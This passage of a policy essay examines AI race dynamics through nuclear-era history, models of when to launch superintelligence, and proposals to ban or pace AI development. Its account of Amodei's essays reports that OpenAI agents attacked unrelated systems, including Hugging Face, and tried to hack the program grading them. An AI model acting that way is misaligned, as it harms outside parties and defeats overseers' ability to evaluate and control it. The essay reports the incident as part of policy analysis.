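Governments may not agree with Fearon, though, and they act on what they believe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, weigh the arguments for and against expecting an attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes an attack less likely, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless computing. Yet leaders risked nuclear war over Cuba to stop a rival gaining an advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is a likely place for such a crisis. Estimates of the danger vary widely, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the top of the range and Burdette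 and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, near the bottom.

A country in the lead could also try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. A government that breaks a public promise normally loses trust, but this matters little if it no longer needs anyone's trust. Its leaders may also change, or want more once they can have it. Rivals who were certain that the United States would gain overwhelming power would therefore find its promises hard to believe.

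In practice, rivals would be unsure whether such power is possible, whether America would get it and whether America would abuse it. Patell and Guest conclude that modest reassurance might then be enough. The bargaining example supports this, since the declining state waits if it puts the chance of a sudden fall at 30%. A rising state can also give away some of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make matching gains in territory. Sharing AI technology might do the same, but it would also spread the technology's dangers.

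### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to prevent a nuclear arms race while it was still the only country with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made fuel for bombs. The authority would inspect all countries and do its own research, so its staff could recognise a secret weapons project. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

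The Soviet Union responded within a week by proposing the opposite sequence. All countries would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, controls would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect because the Soviet Union did not consent to it.

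Both sides faced a commitment problem in the dispute over the order of steps. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs and might change its mind. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for new ones. Even after complete disarmament, American scientists would still have known how to build them.

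Better terms might have brought the two sides closer, but probably not to an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. It also did not help that the United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific a few weeks after Baruch's speech. Any agreement between the United States and China on AI would also have to settle who gives up what first, and computer code is far easier to hide than a uranium plant.

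### The proposals for preventive war

Others wanted to preserve the monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had led the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, the American navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace.

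President Harry Truman's government disowned Matthews's speech, and Truman told Americans that their country did not believe in preventive war. The idea repelled many officials, but they also had practical reasons to reject it. The United States had fewer than a dozen bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. NSC-68, a planning paper of April 1950, estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still take over most of Europe and Asia. In terms of the bargaining example, the losses from war would have been far too large to justify it.

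American leaders also did not know how little time they had. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, and the United States found out days later, when an aircraft collected radioactive dust. Anyone who had relied on the CIA's estimate to plan an attack just before the Soviet Union had a bomb would have attacked years too late. A nuclear programme needs mines, reactors and thousands of workers, and it ends in an explosion that instruments can detect from far away. An AI project produces fewer detectable signs, which strengthens the objection that rivals may not see the shift coming.

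The first Soviet bomb also shifted the balance of power only gradually, because the Soviet Union needed most of the following decade to build forces that could reliably reach American cities. This gave both sides time to adjust. An AI system that helped design its own successors might leave much less time.

The supporters of preventive war expected a world with two nuclear powers to end in nuclear war, and so far they have been wrong. A preventive attack would certainly have killed very large numbers of people to avert a war that might never come. But if the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had ended differently, survivors might have thought the supporters were right. The decision not to attack was sound given what people knew in the 1940s, because an attack was unlikely even to achieve its aim.

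### Living with the danger

With prevention abandoned, both powers came to rely on deterrence. Neither would attack if it expected the other to have enough weapons left to destroy it in return. They put missiles in submarines and underground silos so that a surprise attack could not destroy every missile. The two came close to war before both could be fairly sure of retaliating. They reached that point by the later 1960s, which reduced the pressure to fire first in a crisis.

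In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy's military advisers pressed for air strikes, but he chose a naval blockade, which left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to reconsider. After 13 days Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Each side gave up some military strength, much as Fearon's theory implies they should.

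Neither leader fully controlled events. On 27 October, the most dangerous day, a Soviet crew shot down an American aircraft over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. American planners also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion.

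Each of the measures that governments adopted in these years dealt with a particular weakness:

- **The hotline.** During the crisis, a long message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter link.
- **Locks on weapons.** Kennedy ordered these in June 1962, four months before the crisis, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Troops could not use a locked weapon without a code from higher up.
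- **The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** Countries began signing it in 1968. Those without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

The hotline and the locks made an unintended war less likely. They were much easier to achieve than the Baruch Plan because neither side had to trust the other or give up any warheads. The treaty required more of countries and probably achieved more. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American and Soviet pressure on allies, and American promises to defend them, also kept the number down.

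These measures came slowly. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, points out in his chapter for Perry World House that the superpowers set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis made the need for one clear, and that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. The hotline opened 14 years after the first Soviet bomb. If events moved ten times as fast, governments would have about 17 months to go through the same process, including the crisis.

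### What a survived near miss proves

The world has gone 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test without a nuclear war. If the risk had been 0.1% a year, the chance of this would have been 93%. At 1% a year it would have been 46%, and at 5% only 2%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. In 1968 it was not yet strong evidence even against 5%, since the chance of 19 years without a nuclear war would have been 38% at that rate.

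Near misses give more information, but people interpret them in opposite ways. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented the explosion. Pessimists can argue that a safe system would not have depended on one switch, or on one officer in Arkhipov's case. They have a better argument, at least about these two cases, than optimists, who can say that the switch and Arkhipov did their jobs. Even if ten independent incidents each had only a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance that at least one would do so was about 40%.

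Nobody knows how likely any incident was to lead to war. Kennedy later put the chance of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had attended the same meetings and read the same reports, but thought the chance was about one in 100.

Surviving one period of grave danger shows that people can live through decades of it, but not that they were likely to. It is also weak evidence about dangers with different features. Nuclear weapons do not copy themselves or improve their own design, and only governments have ever owned them. In 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev could end the Cuban missile crisis by agreeing with each other. A crisis over AI might also involve several companies, and perhaps a system that nobody controlled.

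The nuclear danger never ended. The number of warheads kept rising for more than two decades after the Cuban missile crisis, to around 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and about 12,000 remain. False alarms also continued. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. Even a risk of 0.1% a year would add up to an 18% chance of nuclear war over two centuries.

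## Hurry or wait: models of the timing

If danger adds up for every year that a chaotic era lasts, as it has in the nuclear age, crossing the era quickly should be safer. Some writers expect an aligned superintelligence to end the danger, in which case each year of delay would add risk. But developers who hurry have less time to make the superintelligence safe. Models of this tradeoff give answers that range from launching immediately to waiting for decades, mostly because they differ on how dangerous the wait is and whose lives to count.

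### When waiting stops paying

A minimal model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, sets state risk against transition risk. Let d be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe. Let p be the chance that launching superintelligence now would cause one, and suppose that safety work reduces p at a rate of g a year. If the launch comes after t years, the chance of a good outcome is

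P(t) = e^(−dt) × (1 − p₀·e^(−gt)),

where p₀ is the transition risk at the start. The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch.

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about g·p. It also brings a chance d of catastrophe, but this matters only if the launch would have gone well, which has a chance of 1 − p. Waiting stops paying when the gain equals the loss, so that g·p = d·(1 − p), or

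p = d/(d + g).

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk, and that safety work reduces this risk by 10% a year.

| Background hazard per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 5% | 33% | None | 80% |

An immediate launch gives an 80% chance in every row. With a hazard of 5% a year, the starting risk of 20% is already below 33%, the level at which waiting stops improving that chance. In this example, waiting has no benefit once the background hazard reaches 2.5% a year.

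Waiting is worth more when the wait is less chaotic, so anything that makes the wait safer strengthens the case for going slowly. The best achievable chance depends only on the ratio of d to g, so halving the background hazard helps exactly as much as doubling the speed of safety research. In the middle row, either change raises the chance from 84% to 89%. Besides saving lives directly, defences against pandemics and war therefore make it less dangerous to take time over AI.

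Any figure for the background hazard is a guess. Ord puts total existential risk this century at one in six, including about one in ten from AI. The remaining risk is roughly 7% a century, or less than 0.1% a year, so a chaotic era would have to raise it more than thirtyfold to justify an immediate launch in the example. That would be a large increase even for a very bad period. A war or pandemic that killed tens of millions would not count towards d unless humanity failed to recover from it.

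McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, makes a similar comparison with different guesses. He puts the risk of an immediate launch at 50% and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers it by about one percentage point. Delay then lowers the total risk unless other dangers add more than about one point a year. Natural dangers add far less than that, so any case for hurrying has to rest on dangers that people create.

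The rule can mislead when the hazard changes, because it checks only whether a slightly longer wait would help. Suppose the background hazard is 5% a year for three years and then falls to 0.1% a year. Launching at once, as the rule recommends, would give an 80% chance of a good outcome, but launching after 30 years would give 83%. If the high-hazard period lasted five years, the same 30-year wait would give only 75%. Whether a chaotic era is worth waiting out can therefore depend on how long it lasts.

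### Faster growth as an escape

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, extend the case for speed to technology in general. Their simplest model assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and that the world passes through each level once. The total hazard it accumulates is

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA,

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly hazard at that level and dA/dt is the speed of progress. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time that the world spends at each level, and so halves the total hazard.

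Faster progress may still look more dangerous to the people living through it, because the high-hazard years arrive sooner. Permanent stagnation is the worst choice in this model, because a catastrophe will eventually happen if technology stops at a level with any hazard.

This argument helps only if the hazard eventually falls as technology advances. In Aschenbrenner's earlier model, which Thorstad criticised, it fell because society grew richer. The 2024 version keeps that mechanism, but the danger comes from technology instead of consumption. A society reduces the hazard by giving up some potential consumption, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection, and richer societies are willing to give up more.

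The result depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists express with a number called γ. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being when γ is 1, and less than the previous doubling when γ is higher. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that long-run survival is possible in their model only if γ is above 1. Otherwise, even a government that makes the best tradeoff keeps accepting enough danger to make an eventual catastrophe certain.

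They illustrate the model with γ = 1.5, a typical estimate, and a present hazard of 0.1% a year. With these values, the hazard rises for about another 25 years and then declines, and the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is about 65%. A sudden leap that skipped ten years of progress would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If hurrying also added slightly more than one percentage point to the risk from the transition to superintelligence, that added risk would cancel the gain.

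Several changes to the assumptions weaken or reverse the argument:

- **The danger comes from developing technology.** If every discovery carries a fixed risk, the speed of discovery makes no difference. If running several risky projects at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, speed can increase the total risk.
- **Safety improves with time, whatever the pace of technology.** Treaties and institutions may take as many years to build in a fast world as in a slow one. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, faster progress then reduces the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero.
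- **Governments choose badly.** A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, objected that even very rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear conquest. Safety spending may also never come if AI systems with fixed values take control before anyone recognises the risk, a possibility that *The Economics of p(doom)* raises.
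- **The peak is very high.** In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter doubts that speeding up makes sense if the world is still at low risk and has a very dangerous peak ahead. Twenty years at 5% a year carry a 63% risk. At 0.1% a year, it would take a thousand years to accumulate as much.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss the first two of these and warn that the benefit of speed could disappear if policy is bad enough. They also model all technology accelerating together, whereas an AI race speeds up one part of it. If AI made pathogens easier to design before it made them easier to stop, the world would move to a more dangerous mixture of technologies rather than move faster along the same path. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of growth usually minimises risk, and that this rate may be high.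 Permanent stagnation is therefore a poor goal, but it does not follow that AI companies are now moving too slowly.

### How much risk is prosperity worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks a different question, which is how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it as long as

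value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk.

For an average American, the left side is about six, since a year of life is worth $250,000 by a typical estimate and yearly consumption is about $40,000.

If the extinction risk is 1% a year, the right side is ten, so using AI is worthwhile at first. When γ is 1, people should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, which would make them 57% richer and carry a 4% chance of extinction. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the right side is only five, and they should not start. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures, so his model is more useful for understanding what the decision depends on than for deciding what to do.

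In a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) extends the model to allow a pause for safety work. He later found that his code had searched for the best pause only near its starting point. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice in some cases where the original had not found one.

Even infinite wealth would not justify a large risk when γ is 2, because well-being then has an upper limit. But Jones finds that large risks can become acceptable even to cautious people if AI also helps people to live much longer. AI then offers extra life in return for a risk to life, and the value of extra life does not shrink the way the value of extra consumption does.

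### Bostrom's case for an early launch

Bostrom builds his argument on this exception. He considers only the interests of people alive now and compares superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so never launching it is also deadly.

His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

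(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

This threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%.

The choice is less stark when people can also wait. Bostrom's basic timing model adds the years that people expect to live before the launch to the years they can expect after it. Waiting stops paying when the risk of the launch falls to

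p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ is the chance after a successful one and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With 40 years left on average, Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%. This is nearly the same rule as Binder's, except that ordinary death has taken the place of human extinction. The change makes an enormous difference. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait was 30 years when the background hazard was 0.1%. In Bostrom's model it is less than a year, even if the world is perfectly calm.

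The 2.5% figure probably makes waiting look worse than it is. It implies 200 million deaths a year in a world of about eight billion people, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. A constant hazard spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. With 0.8% in the formula, the best wait in the example is about 11 years. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. Bostrom's model would still favour a fairly early launch, but the best wait in the example would allow most of a decade of extra safety work instead of a few months.

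Bostrom then varies the other assumptions. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because the system soon becomes safe, and very slow progress also favours one because waiting achieves little. The longest waits occur when the starting risk is high and progress is between these extremes. If people care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life are worth less to them and they should wait longer, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatience favours launching sooner. Aversion to risk also lengthens the wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst-off would bring the launch forward.

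### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system that they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into phases:

| Phase | What happens | Speed of safety progress | Possible length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has the final system, so researchers study weaker ones | Moderate | Until the system exists |
| 2a | Researchers examine the real system and raise its abilities slowly | Very fast | Weeks to months |
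| 2b | They continue with help from advanced AI, but the easiest work is done | Fast | About a year |
| 2c | The remaining problems are harder | Similar to phase 1 | Several years |
| 2d | Only fundamental research is left | Very slow | Indefinite |

Bostrom's formula shows why this pattern favours a short pause near the end, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety work halves the risk every four months, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 1%. If progress then slows to 5% a year, waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is above 32%. A developer whose system still carried a 10% risk should therefore keep working through the fast phases and launch when progress slows. In many of Bostrom's scenarios the best pause lasts for months or a few years. In some, it is even worth speeding up phase 1 to reach the fast phases sooner.

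Deciding when to launch based on test results could work better than setting a fixed date. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they are useless if the developer has already decided to launch.

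The strategy depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. Better access to the system should help, but a more capable system may also be better at hiding its faults. Researchers might not know they had reached phase 2a until the system was already dangerous. The strategy also requires companies and governments to stop when launching would bring them the greatest advantage.

Bostrom adds that the world may become more dangerous just before the launch. Systems slightly weaker than superintelligence could spread biological weapons or set off a major war, while any medical advances would take years to reach most people. He concludes that death rates are more likely to rise than fall then, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. Doubling the death rate in his model makes the best pause only modestly shorter, though a larger increase would shorten it more.

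This stage would be a chaotic era in the sense used here, and it would come when time for safety work was most valuable. One response is to shorten the pause. Another is to prepare for it, for example by improving defences against pathogens before the system exists, so that the full pause is safe enough to take. This is consistent with Bostrom's model, in which a large fall in death rates would make much longer waits worthwhile.

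### Who counts, and who consents

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, accuses Bostrom of recklessness. He objects that Bostrom leaves out people not yet born and focuses on how long and how pleasantly people live rather than on what they want. Many people want humanity to continue after their own deaths. Häggström expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of human extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but his guess is plausible.

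Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström calls this a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for haste and then deny that he recommends it. Häggström also fears that policymakers will take the calculations literally. In replies to readers, Bostrom said that he does not endorse this viewpoint as the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it may be part of a sensible view and is therefore worth working out separately, as his earlier papers did for the view that gives future generations full weight. He also noted that voters and governments mostly put people alive today first.

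That is a fair defence of the method, but the results are very sensitive to leaving out later generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's basic model favours launching after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. People now alive would then live an average of about 774 more years. If they were willing to give up just a tenth of those years for the sake of later generations, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%, about half as high.

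Another reader attacked the 97% threshold. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. By the same calculation, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, yet the reader argued that it would be better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants.

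Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only when launching increases life expectancy, and his later models add other considerations. He also thought killing people by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers were the same, and that a lottery would leave some people with very long lives and others with none. The reader answered that the later models raise the same problem at lower percentages, such as the 32% above. Bostrom's distinction is also weaker for a developer who knows the risk and chooses to launch than for a bystander who fails to stop progress.

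Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A patient agrees to a dangerous operation, whereas a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not answer this directly in his paper, although he says that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own. A defender could reply that people who would have accepted the risk will also die during the wait. But nobody would have imposed those deaths on them, and most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them.

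Some readers also doubted that superintelligence is the only route to longer lives. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-ageing medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. Other readers pointed out that the models treat death as the worst outcome, although a superintelligence that obeyed a cruel ruler could subject people to something worse.

### The most impatient developer

All these models treat the launch as a single decision, but Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the date. The people who could launch have different reasons to hurry. In Binder's model, if safety work reduces the risk from launching by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk falls to about 1%. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch when the risk reached 9%. A ruler aged 85, with about a 10% chance of dying within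 a year, would launch at a risk of 50% if he cared only about his own survival and expected superintelligence to save him.

Safety research could then backfire. If a new technique cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the threatened government might launch immediately, although the risk was still eight times the level at which humanity should stop waiting. If several developers can launch, the least patient one sets the date for everyone, so a careful developer gains little by waiting unless it can persuade or compel the others to wait too.

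## Slowing or stopping AI to avoid the instability

Most proposals to slow or stop AI try to hold back every developer that matters, through a law, a treaty or a shared promise. They range from a worldwide ban on superintelligence to a two-week wait inside a single company, but all of them need the same four premises:

1. Slower progress gives institutions and safety researchers more time.
2. They use that time well.
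3. Somebody can enforce the slowdown on those who would rather not slow down.
4. Enforcing it does not cause worse instability than it prevents.

Satisfying all four at once is hard. One company can delay a training run by six weeks without threatening anybody, but this gives the world very little extra time. A ban lasting decades would give it plenty, but governments would need inspectors, penalties and perhaps bombs to enforce it.

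### A worldwide ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for the strictest version of this approach in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to train a system to have the goals its developers intend, and that a superintelligence with other goals would have no reason to keep people alive. If they are right, nobody can win the race to build one, because it makes no difference who builds it first.

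They want a treaty under which governments move the most advanced chips into data centres that international inspectors can monitor. To be safe, they would limit unmonitored chips to around eight of the best from 2024. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, the others would have to be ready to destroy it, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power.

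The practical advantage of such a ban is that inspectors would count chips and check electricity use rather than judge whether a particular model is safe, which nobody can do reliably. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and very few companies can make the chips or the machines that print them.

Better methods would erode this advantage. Suppose the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year. After five years, a developer could do with one chip what once took 243, so a limit that was strict when governments signed the treaty would have become loose. That is a good reason to restrict research as well, but a few people working on a new idea are much harder to detect than a data centre.

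Parts of the proposal have reached American politics, though in bills that could not bind developers in China. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department of AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill, which *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties.

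A permanent ban makes most sense to people who are nearly certain of disaster. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 30%, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. At those odds, a long delay that made AI safer could be better than giving it up.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a plan for such a delay in *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress that this "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040; without a deal, it would have arrived in 2030. ITmedia gives the plan's main steps.

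| Years | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop developing new models for a time. People go on using the existing ones. |
| 2030 | Most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that oversees AI development. |
| 2030–35 | Countries put AI to work in stages, but developers keep its abilities at or below those of top human experts. |
| 2035–39 | The limit stays in place while researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that they have succeeded. |
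| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit, and AI develops into superintelligence. |

Under the plan in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, developers would have to make all their AI research public, and dozens of companies in several countries would catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* argues that this openness would let governments see what others are doing and enforce the rules. It would also prevent a handful of people from controlling the world's only superintelligences for some months, which the forecasters consider almost as alarming as losing control of AI.

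The countries would also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which they threaten each other's computing power, similar to MAIM. Public research would make it easier to see when a rival had crossed the line, at least for projects that aren't hidden.

Even this slow path is very fast by ordinary standards. By 2035 in the scenario, the economy is doubling about once a year, which would take about 23 years at 3% annual growth. AI and robots do around 85% of all work by then. If that meant Americans lost 85% of their roughly 160 million jobs over five years, about 27 million people would lose their jobs each year, a hundred times the rate Kinder estimated for the decline of American manufacturing.

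Plan A includes a public dividend to make up for lost wages, which reaches about $1 million a year for each American in 2035. But tax systems, schools and pension funds would still have to adapt to an economy that doubled every year, so the plan might prevent the failures that humanity could not recover from and still allow a chaotic era. Its supporters could reasonably call this the right priority, but a country that adopted the plan would still need to prepare for years of upheaval.

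### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI so that safety work and institutions can keep up. It gained wide support inside the industry in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for pacing. As Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

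Dario Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

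He proposed that companies give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that democracies then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added an outline for American legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It moved this stage from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law that made every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.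 He still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting the models themselves. On 22 November he proposed that developers agree not to pass certain thresholds until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

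perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would promise not to go below a certain number.

Developers already calculate perplexity, and it usually falls steadily as they spend more on pretraining. But the result depends on the test text, and later training can make a model much more useful without lowering its perplexity. Pachocki allowed for other measurements and did not suggest a first limit or a starting date. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anybody can measure the frontier and prefers the word "pacing" to "pause".

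### How much time the measures would buy

Anthropic's six-week delay probably gives the world a few extra days, according to AI Futures Project estimates that Eli Lifland reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock used the same group's model to estimate how a waiting period would affect when superintelligence arrives.

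| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities come 2–3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research comes 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| Wait of 60–90 days | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

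The first figure is so low because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods in smaller experiments and use them when the large run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay, but the estimate would have to be about 15 times too low for a six-week pause to cause a six-week delay.

Amodei called the delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate: a company can lose much of its lead over a rival without changing when the first dangerous model appears, since the rival is still developing its own models.

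Waiting periods do more because they slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that its speed is proportional to the ability of the best model that researchers may use. If each model has to wait τ days, they are always using the best model of τ days ago. Ability then grows at a rate g that satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ),

where k is the growth rate without a wait.

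| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 119 days | 146 days |
| 30 days | 39 days | 60 days |
| 7 days | 14 days | 29 days |

If progress doubles every 110 days, close to METR's recent estimate for time horizons, a 60-day wait makes each doubling take a third longer. If progress became fast enough to double every week, the same wait would make each doubling take four times as long. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits because the rule has the largest effect when the process is close to running away.

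The calculation overstates the rule's effect in two ways. People and computing power also drive research, and they would not have to wait. Lifland's estimate also assumes that the wait would apply to every improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

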